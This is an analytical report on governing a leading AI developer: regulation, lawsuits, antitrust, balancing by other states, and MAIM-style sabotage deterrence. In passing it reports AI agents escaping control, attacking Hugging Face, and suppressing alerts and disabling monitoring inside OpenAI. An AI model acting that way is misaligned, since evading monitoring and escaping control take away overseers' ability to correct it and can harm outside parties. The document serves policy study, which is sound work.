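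These laws mainly give the state information. California could fine a leading developer for hiding a risk, but the company could report a serious risk accurately and carry on. The information might still prompt a body with stronger powers, such as the federal government, to act.

### Federal measures of 2026

In June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release. The scheme was nearly final by late July. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, however, Hess (2026) found it unclear how reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. After the withdrawal of Fable 5, a company might well doubt that it could refuse to take part.

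On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
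3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other public companies use similar arrangements, as the National Law Review points out, but the accord has no legal force. It sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, doesn't define an independent auditor and doesn't require companies to publish the results. A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies objects to its wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use the firmer word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards.

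On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines for the accord. They would form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Missing these dates carries no penalty, but a company that falsely claimed to have met them might be sued for deceiving the public.

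On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, in February 2027. Clayton has told developers to report incidents and is considering making this compulsory. MeriTalk reports that he cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the force may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

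The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over information. It opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and subpoenaed them in mid-October for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Under its general powers, however, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It first obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company disobeys. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps shape policy for the companies his agency is investigating.

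### Models that never leave the company

A leader that used its best model only internally would avoid many of these rules. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. A recital in the act excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The act also exempts research and testing before a model is placed on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

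The Hugging Face case has exposed a dispute about the limits of that exemption. Some lawyers think the act doesn't cover models still being tested. A Commission official replied that it does if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. No court has decided the point. Even on the Commission's reading, a leader could keep a powerful model for its own research without taking on these duties, as long as the model stayed contained.

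California's transparency act requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. Most of a short burst of research could still happen before the next summary is due.

| Measure | Covers a purely internal model? | Consequence of disobeying |
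|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly not, while the model stays contained | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover |
| California's transparency act | Yes, through risk plans and summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably, since it follows California's approach | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's safety audits | Only if auditors can examine unreleased models | Depends on the state's enforcement |
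| Federal pre-release review | No, because it concerns public release | None |
| White House accord | Yes, during training | None |

### Lawsuits over harm

Liability law can apply to an internal model once it harms someone outside the company. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, accusing it of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and said it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

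California is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000. It could be far higher if the court treated each misled customer as a separate violation, as California courts have sometimes done. Profits from the misconduct may be hard to calculate, because internal tests don't earn anything directly.

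A court order to stop could constrain a leader more than these payments. Eight other states have sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, and Arkansas has asked the court to halt testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. A judge could order the halt within weeks, before a full trial, if the state showed that it would probably win and that waiting would cause serious harm. But the judge would have to decide which safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI would probably dispute an Arkansas court's power over research done in other states.

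Without such an early order, liability is slow. California took about four months after the attack to file its case, and a trial and appeals could take years. Courts also usually act after some harm has occurred. The threat of damages does little to deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, since no court can collect more than the company owns.

### Antitrust and the seven-year AT&T case

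American antitrust law forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals, for example by making suppliers refuse to serve them. A company that gained its lead simply by doing better research would not have broken that law, however far ahead it was. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, identifies four areas where a large company could exclude others: computing resources, data, access to models and the channels through which products reach customers.

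The case against the telephone company AT&T shows what a completed monopoly suit can achieve. The Justice Department sued in January 1949 and settled seven years later. The settlement required AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge and to stay out of industries other than telecommunications. Corrigan cites research finding that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 per cent. Start-ups used AT&T's work on the transistor to help build the American semiconductor industry.

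The case also revealed that AT&T had invented answering machines and other products but kept them off the market because they might hurt its existing business. A court could similarly order a dominant AI developer to license a model it had used only internally. Rivals with the necessary chips could run a copy immediately, whereas AT&T's competitors had to turn patents into products first.

Such an order would have to come much sooner than it did for AT&T. A rival three months behind would reach the leader's January 1949 position by April, and in the following years the leader could gain whatever independence it wanted. The settlement also left AT&T with its telephone monopoly. The government sued again in 1974, and the company was broken up in 1984. The threat of a case could still affect a leader earlier, by discouraging it from signing exclusive contracts or buying a rival.

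Antitrust law can also protect a leader from its competitors. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to several AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow their research. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit*, the subscribers accept that each company may slow down alone, but object to a joint decision that makes their subscriptions less valuable. If the subscribers win, rivals will find it harder to agree on limits that might restrain a leader, unless the government approves. The companies' meetings under the White House accord could raise the same problem.

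### Lobbying and the company's own evidence

A leading developer can also try to prevent a duty from becoming law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering where people used them. The transparency act he signed a year later relies mainly on disclosure. His November 2026 proposals, which followed a series of escapes by AI agents, would revive the shutdown requirement. Lobbying may not have decided the veto, but the veto delayed a shutdown requirement in California by at least two years.

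Once a duty exists, regulators still depend heavily on what the company tells them. California claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, other public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so even honest answers from a company may be incomplete.

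Regulators can get evidence from independent experts, employees and victims. The AI Office may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, according to a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, and the Commission can fine a company that denies it access. California protects employees who report serious dangers. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents had taken.

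This evidence makes it harder for a company to hide a problem, but a leading developer could still limit how much evidence outsiders get. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it, and can examine only the models the company provides. If a model stays inside the company, no outside victim will have records of an attack. Employees might know the most, but if AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would know enough to warn anyone.

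## Whether other states would balance against a leader

A foreign government that can't restrain a leading developer through its own laws could try to offset the developer's power, which political scientists call balancing. A state can balance internally, by building up its own strength, or externally, by allying with others. Scholars developed the theory for rival states with armies, so it needs some adjustment to fit a company.

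### Power, threat and profit

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, wrote the best-known modern version of balance-of-power theory in 1979. No world government protects states from each other, so each must see to its own survival. If one state becomes much stronger than the rest, it may attack or coerce them later even if it means no harm now, so they have reason to offset its power while they can. Waltz summarized this by saying that in international politics "success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*).

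Stephen Walt, another American political scientist, argued that states respond to threat more than to strength. The threat a state poses depends on its total power, distance, ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. According to Schweller, this explains why the winning coalitions in both world wars grew larger than they needed to be. States kept joining the stronger side because they thought the weaker side was more dangerous.

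Under Walt's balance-of-threat theory, other states have less reason to oppose an AI company than under Waltz's balance-of-power theory. A company that sells useful software and commands no troops doesn't look aggressive, and if it keeps its best model to itself, other governments can't judge its ability to attack. But distance would not protect them, since a hacking system can reach any country. A serious attack traced to the company could alarm governments everywhere at once.

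A state can also side with the stronger power, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Walt treated this mainly as giving in to a threat, and thought it was rare. Schweller thinks it is much more common, because many states join the stronger side to share in its gains, whether or not anyone threatens them. A state whose support could decide a contest may even give that support to whichever side offers the most.

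Balancing can also be slow. Robert Kaufman, one of the critics Schweller discusses, argues that the Western democracies were slow to respond to Hitler even though he had given ample warning of his aims. Walt replies that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. On either account, they did not respond in full until about six years after Hitler took power. States that waited that long for proof of an AI company's intentions would miss a burst of research that lasted months.

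### A lead too large to offset

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no equal. *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts that Waltz expected other great powers to emerge soon and restore the balance. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American dominance would last.

*World Out of Balance* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2008) explains why states might never balance against a leader. States try to stop a rival from becoming dominant, but once it is dominant, opposing it becomes too difficult, and further growth in its power makes opposition less likely. In 2006 the United States spent $528.6 billion on defence, while the other six major powers together spent about $277 billion. To match it, those six would have had to act together and nearly double their spending, and four of them were American allies. The European Union had a larger economy than the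 United States, but all 27 members had to agree on any decision about defence.

Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, replies that states can balance without an arms race. One of his examples is "leash-slipping", in which a state builds up its own capabilities so it can act independently of the dominant power, even though it doesn't expect that power to attack. Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, still holds that other countries cannot match American power by arming or forming alliances. A reply in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) argues that the existence of balancing matters more than its intensity, and questions whether America's technological lead would decide a war with China.

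If Brooks and Wohlforth are right about the threshold, other states would have to oppose an AI leader before it became dominant, when they had the least evidence of danger. The United States built its military lead over decades, in full view of its rivals, whereas in the earlier example of automated AI research, the capability gap grew fivefold in three months.

Whether states balance may also depend on what the leader wants from them. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances. European states often combined against the strongest land power but much less often against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers cared more about access to markets than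 about taking territory from other great powers.

An AI company would also want customers rather than land, so it might provoke as little opposition as a sea power did. But if its systems replaced foreign firms and workers, it could deprive a state of tax revenue and independence without wanting any territory, and governments might then see its trade as the threat.

### Why each state might wait for the others

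Even states that agree about the danger may fail to act, because each would prefer the others to bear the cost. Suppose ten states could restrain a company if at least six banned its services. Success would be worth $5 billion to each state, including those that had not joined. Joining the ban would cost a state $3 billion in lost access, whether or not the ban succeeded.

| Other states that join | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
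|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Lose $3 billion | Nothing |
| Exactly 5 | Gain $2 billion | Nothing |
| 6 to 9 | Gain $2 billion | Gain $5 billion |

If all ten states joined, each would gain $2 billion. But a state does better by joining only if exactly five others join. If each of the other nine has a 50 per cent chance of joining, the chance that exactly five join is about 25 per cent (126 in 512). Joining would then cost the state $3 billion and add an expected benefit of about $1.2 billion, so it stays out.

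A treaty that took effect only after six states had signed would remove the risk of paying for nothing. The company could still defeat it by offering some states access. The sixth state to sign would gain $2 billion, so access worth $2.5 billion would keep it out. Making that offer to five of the ten states would prevent any group of six from forming. This would cost the company $12.5 billion, while a successful ban would be worth $50 billion to the ten states before their own costs.

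Some states could act without a coalition. China is large enough that restraining an American leader might be worthwhile for it even if no other state helped. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines without anyone else's agreement, but it would also face American retaliation alone.

### When the leader is a company

Foreign governments would have to decide whether a leading company was acting for its host state, which can be hard to tell. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under government orders in June 2026, foreign customers lost access just as they would have if the company and the government had planned it together. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that AI developers have legal obligations to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. A foreign government therefore can't be sure whose interests will prevail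 in a crisis.

If other states treated the company as an arm of the United States, they would have to offset American military and economic power too, and Brooks and Wohlforth's argument about cost would fully apply. Treating it as a private firm would be much easier. They could tax it, exclude it or refuse to supply it, and the company would have no army to retaliate with. But the American government might retaliate on the company's behalf if it saw these measures as an attack on the country's technology.

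The host state might also want the company restrained, especially if the company had begun to threaten the state's authority. A coalition that included the host would be far stronger than one of foreign states alone. The United States can send officials into the company's offices and data centres, and the June order showed that it can act within a day. Foreign intelligence services that learned something alarming about the company might achieve more by telling Washington than by organising a boycott.

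But the American government might respond by taking control of the company's systems and using them itself. Foreign states would then have helped transfer the lead from the company to a superpower. A foreign government that feared the United States more than the company might prefer to leave the company alone, or demand international oversight before sharing what it knew.

### The American nuclear monopoly

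The American monopoly on atomic bombs is the best-known case of only one state having a weapon that looked decisive. It lasted from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

The atomic monopoly gave the United States less influence over Soviet policy than some American officials had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviets more accommodating, but the conference ended without agreement. Over the next few years Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied for almost a year.

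One reason was that the United States had few bombs, perhaps nine in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948. The Soviet army also offset them. Brooks and Wohlforth judge that the Soviet Union kept overall military parity at the start of the Cold War because it was better able to seize territory in Europe and Asia. A nuclear attack might have led the Soviet Union to occupy western Europe. The threat of such an attack was also hard to believe in most disputes, since few people expected the United States to destroy Soviet cities over the government of Poland.

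The bomb may still have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin ever intended one. The United States was reluctant to use its bombs during its monopoly, so the record doesn't show what it could have achieved by using them freely.

Other states responded much as Walt's theory would suggest. The Soviet Union balanced internally with an urgent weapons programme, and spies in the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, helped it to copy an American design. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Western European states had more to fear from the nearby Soviet army than from distant American bombers, so they joined the United States, which still had the monopoly, in founding NATO in April 1949. Britain, though a close ally, started its own programme after Congress restricted nuclear cooperation in 1946,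 and tested a bomb in 1952.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways, most of which favour the leader. A leading AI system could help design better systems and so widen the lead, which atomic bombs could not do. The Soviet Union could deter an American attack with far fewer bombs than the United States had, but a developer that reached the leader's old level might still be far behind. Bombs were useful mainly for extreme threats. A leader could use AI to gain influence in smaller ways, such as stealing secrets or outcompeting foreign companies, and would have less reason to hold back. Finally, the bombing of Hiroshima made the new weapon public knowledge, but a company could keep its best model secret.

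Other differences from the nuclear case favour the followers. A rival with enough chips could run a stolen model at once, while Soviet engineers with stolen bomb designs still had to produce plutonium. The American government owned its bombs, whereas an AI company would have to deal with its own government. Several states also have nuclear weapons now. Unless AI made those weapons vulnerable, they could offset an AI lead as the Soviet army once offset the American bomb.

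### What other states hold now

Countries other than the United States control many things a leading developer needs. The Economist wrote in July 2026 that countries should value chokepoints such as Taiwan's chipmaking, the Netherlands' ASML and South Korea's memory technology.

| Source of leverage | Main holders | When the leader would feel it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, memory and chipmaking machines | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands | Months to years | Usually hurts the leader's rivals too |
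| Raw materials such as rare earths | China | Months | Buyers can stockpile or find other sources |
| Markets | The EU, Japan, India | Weeks | Matters less to a leader short of chips |
| Sites and power for data centres | Gulf states and others | At once for existing sites | Affects only those sites |
| Capital | Gulf states and others | When the leader next needs money | Other investors may step in |
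| Open-weight models | Any state with enough chips to run them | Weeks, if the state has prepared | They trail the best closed models |

Most of these would take effect too slowly to stop a short burst of research. A host government could act much faster by switching off an existing data centre, and more data centres are being built outside the United States. The United Arab Emirates has agreed a framework with Washington for a campus that would use five gigawatts, and Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN is aiming for 2.2 gigawatts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A developer that ran a large share of its work in the Gulf would give Gulf governments some of the power that cloud providers have over it now. It could avoid this by keeping its most important research at home and using the foreign sites to serve customers.

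The Economist suggests a bargain in which an AI developer gets data centres in a country and promises that country the same models America gets. The country could cut the power if the developer broke its promise, and the developer could cut off the models if the country seized the data centres. This would be more reliable than a promise alone. But the American government could still forbid the developer to supply the models, and the country would lose its leverage if the developer no longer needed the data centres.

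Trade also gives a country supporters inside the United States. The Economist points out that developers need revenue to justify their investments, so they have reason to lobby against American restrictions that would hurt large foreign customers. A developer that earned most of its money from its own internal research would have less reason to lobby. A large customer also becomes more dependent as it moves more work onto the developer's models.

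### States without a frontier developer

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from those two countries. Almost every other state rents access from foreign companies. During the June withdrawal, some businesses abroad lost the models in the middle of a task. Customers who bought access through a large cloud platform lost it too, because Anthropic had to disable the models on every platform.

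Governments have responded by seeking more control over the AI their countries use, which they call AI sovereignty. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare a state that relies on foreign models to one that buys fighter aircraft it can't build. The buyer may have a strong air force, but its foreign supplier can stop providing new aircraft. Clancy and Naugle assume that governments will increasingly use access to AI as a tool of diplomacy and alliances. The June order and America's agreement with the Emirates give that assumption some support.

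National programmes have not made countries independent so far. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects have at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre may stop depending on an American cloud provider but still depend on American chips.

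Britain has strong researchers but far less computing power than the leading AI developers. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The EU plans to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000.

The Economist thinks a state-backed attempt to catch up with American frontier models is doomed. OpenAI and Anthropic had already raised well over $100 billion each, and governments have a poor record in this kind of research. The Economist cites Quaero, a rival to Google that the French and German governments announced in 2005 and few people remember.

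A more realistic aim is to control how AI runs within the country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars would buy a government enough computing capacity to run open-weight or licensed models for its most important services. They recommend storing the weights locally and regularly practising the switch from foreign models. Those services would then get worse, but not stop, if the country lost access to the best models.

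The Economist also favours local data centres. It says faster permits and grid connections would help more than subsidies, because AI companies are already willing to pay for compute. The average wait for a grid connection is two years in America, three in Britain and India, and three and a half in Germany and South Korea. A country that started building only after a developer had gained a decisive lead would therefore have little computing capacity of its own to rely on.

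Open-weight models are a less secure fallback than they might seem. In the British and American hacking tests in July, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A country that relied on Kimi K3 for cyber defence could be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a better model. Countries could also lose access to open-weight models, since China might stop its developers from publishing weights, and Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July.

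### Whether access would buy acquiescence

A leader could offer other states its models in return for not opposing it. The Emirates have already made such a bargain with the American government, accepting export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for American technology. If Schweller's account of bandwagoning is right, more such deals are likely. Each government would also worry that if it refused, its neighbours would accept and gain an advantage.

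Sharing the gains might reduce opposition from strong states too. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that the United States must accommodate the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China, to keep its military dominance. A leading AI developer could similarly let other countries profit from its technology. But China has its own frontier developers and would be unlikely to give them up for access that the United States could withdraw.

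The history of satellite navigation suggests that giving other states access to a technology doesn't secure their lasting trust. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this possibility led Russia to revive its own system, China to build BeiDou and even America's European allies to build Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. After the June withdrawal, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

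However, Galileo did not begin offering services until 2016. A leader in the middle of a research burst might need other states to hesitate for only a few months. It could also keep its best model to itself and offer them a weaker one, which might still be better than anything else they could get.

Accepting the offer could make later resistance harder. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who found that states at the centre of a global network can both monitor what passes through it and cut others off. A foreign ministry that used the leader's model to plan sanctions against the leader would send its plans to the leader's servers. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model would be less capable.

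## Whether rivals can credibly threaten to stop a leader

Export bans and coalitions might take too long to stop a short burst of AI research. A rival state could act faster by attacking the company's computers, and the threat alone might persuade the company to hold back.

During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling studied why such threats are hard to make credible. A state makes a threat hoping never to carry it out. If the other side goes ahead anyway, the state must decide whether carrying out the threat is still in its interest, and an opponent who expects it to back down can ignore the threat. A threat is therefore credible if the state would still have reason to carry it out after being defied.

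A threat to attack a leading developer is credible when p × L > C, where p is the chance that the attack works, L is the loss it would avert, and C is what the attacker would lose by attacking, including through retaliation. Suppose L is 100 and C is 20. If p is 0.3, the attack averts an expected loss of 30 and is worth carrying out. If p is 0.1, it averts only 10, so the threat is not credible. The break-even value of p is C/L, or 0.2.

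This assumes the leader would certainly do the damage if nobody stopped it. If the rival thought there was only an even chance of that, the expected loss would fall to 50 and p would have to exceed 0.4.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case that rivals can credibly threaten to stop a leader. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The paper predicts that any great power would disable a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. Because every power knows this, the paper argues, none would try to gain such dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear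 stalemate between the superpowers.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They expect L to be very large, because a state with sole access to superintelligence might be able to defeat even its rivals' nuclear forces. The developer might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

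A state could respond to a rival's AI project in escalating steps, beginning with spying and moving to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities that extend beyond AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other government a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious.

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect this arrangement to be stable on its own. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would consider intolerable, agree on the order of responses and accept inspections. They also want data centres to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and they want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals can't disable them.

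### Whether a rival would notice in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the things rivals can most easily watch, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress. A new algorithm could matter just as much without being visible to satellites. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, although the United States had been monitoring Chinese AI for years.

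A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American agencies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was racing for superintelligence and attack a harmless project. They might also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late to respond, especially since a state that expects sabotage has good reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

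Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it needs inspections to find out whether the rival has crossed it. A government could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that would be a more dangerous kind of coercion.

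The speed of the leader's progress also matters. According to MIRI's essay, automated AI research could plausibly advance too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also thinks China would probably have time to notice, partly because American laboratories are unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. He is less sure that Chinese leaders would foresee the consequences of what their spies found, since many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the leader's advantage lasted only three months, that doubt could delay China's response for most of the time available.

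### Where to draw the line

Progress in AI has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a salami-slicing problem because a developer can get everything it wants through steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line that a state would cross when a huge fleet of AI systems was designing the next generation without people. MIRI considers this about as late as anyone could react. Automation is arriving gradually, so a rival waiting for it to be complete might never see a clear moment to act. But a line drawn early enough to leave a safe margin might forbid normal commercial products, because AI abilities tend to improve together, and a model built to be better at ordinary programming would probably also be better at AI research.

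Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a laboratory could cross a vague line during its normal work.

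A vague line also requires both sides to understand the danger similarly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the threat will influence leaders only if they already believe that going too far would provoke an attack. For now, most governments regard training a large model as legitimate business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes, just as views changed on mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

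MIRI's essay favors drawing the line around things inspectors can count, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Governments would then enforce a rule they had agreed to, though any state could refuse to join.

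### Whether one attack could halt the work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a well-resourced state could halt AI development at a particular data centre almost instantly, by sabotage or military attack. They think no developer can currently prevent this, and that it makes a large lead harder to achieve.

The paper calls the claim plausible rather than certain, and its evidence supports the claim better for military attacks than for hacking. It also notes that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars involving states with strong hacking forces.

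Halting work at one data centre would stop the leader only if several things were true:

- The attacker knows which site is doing the important work.
- The attack gets past the site's defences.
- The repairs take longer than the leader can afford to lose.
- The developer does not have enough chips elsewhere to carry on.

Rivals are unlikely to destroy every copy of a model, because a developer can cheaply store its weights in several places. The chips are harder to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that moving them underground would be difficult. Even Colossus 1 took 122 days to build. If a company was three months ahead and did nearly all its research at one site, it would therefore probably lose its lead before it could rebuild that site after an attack.

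If AI systems did the research and the company spread it equally over five sites, losing one site would slow the research by a fifth. As in the nationalisation example, a rival three months behind would then need fifteen months to catch up. To stop the work completely, the attacker would have to disable all five sites. If each attack had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of disabling all five would be about 33 per cent.

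MIRI's essay argues that sabotage is unlikely to do more than slow a determined developer. Staff track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if somebody interferes. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not yet seen sabotage halt development in any game. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and players' choices in a game are weak evidence of what governments could do.

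Rivals may only need to slow a leader, however. MIRI's essay discusses whether sabotage could keep a state from ever building superintelligence, but a single company loses its lead once it is delayed for longer than its closest competitor needs to catch up, provided the attack spares its competitors. If China sabotaged the leader, the next company in line would probably also be American. To prevent American dominance, China would have to disrupt several developers at once, which would take more resources and invite a stronger response.

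Better algorithms also weaken the threat over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $5.5 million in five years, assuming compute prices stay the same. A developer could hide a project of that size far more easily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence might slow frontier development for a while but would probably not halt it permanently.

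### How fear of retaliation weakens the threat

The target of a threatened attack can threaten to retaliate, which may deter its rival from attacking. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that the United States might be unable to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead, so even a limited strike could look like the start of a nuclear war.

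A small risk of war can greatly increase C. If an attack had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that would do the attacker 300 units of harm, that risk would add 30 to C. With L at 100, if C rose from 20 to 50, p would have to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.2.

RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* concludes that the basic threat in MAIM "just isn't credible". Its author, Michael Mazarr, argues that neither the United States nor China has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. The evidence about individual data centres does not support so strong a claim, but the claim is easier to defend if the aim is to stop a whole country's AI development.

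The ladder of responses partly answers this criticism, because the lower rungs carry less risk. The invented figures below keep L at 100.

| Action | p | p × L | C | Worth carrying out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Open cyberattack | 0.3 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Physical attack | 0.6 | 60 | 80 | No |

On these figures, rivals can credibly threaten repeated sabotage, the option least likely to stop the leader, but not the kind of attack most likely to stop it. This situation resembles the tabletop exercises, in which both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly.

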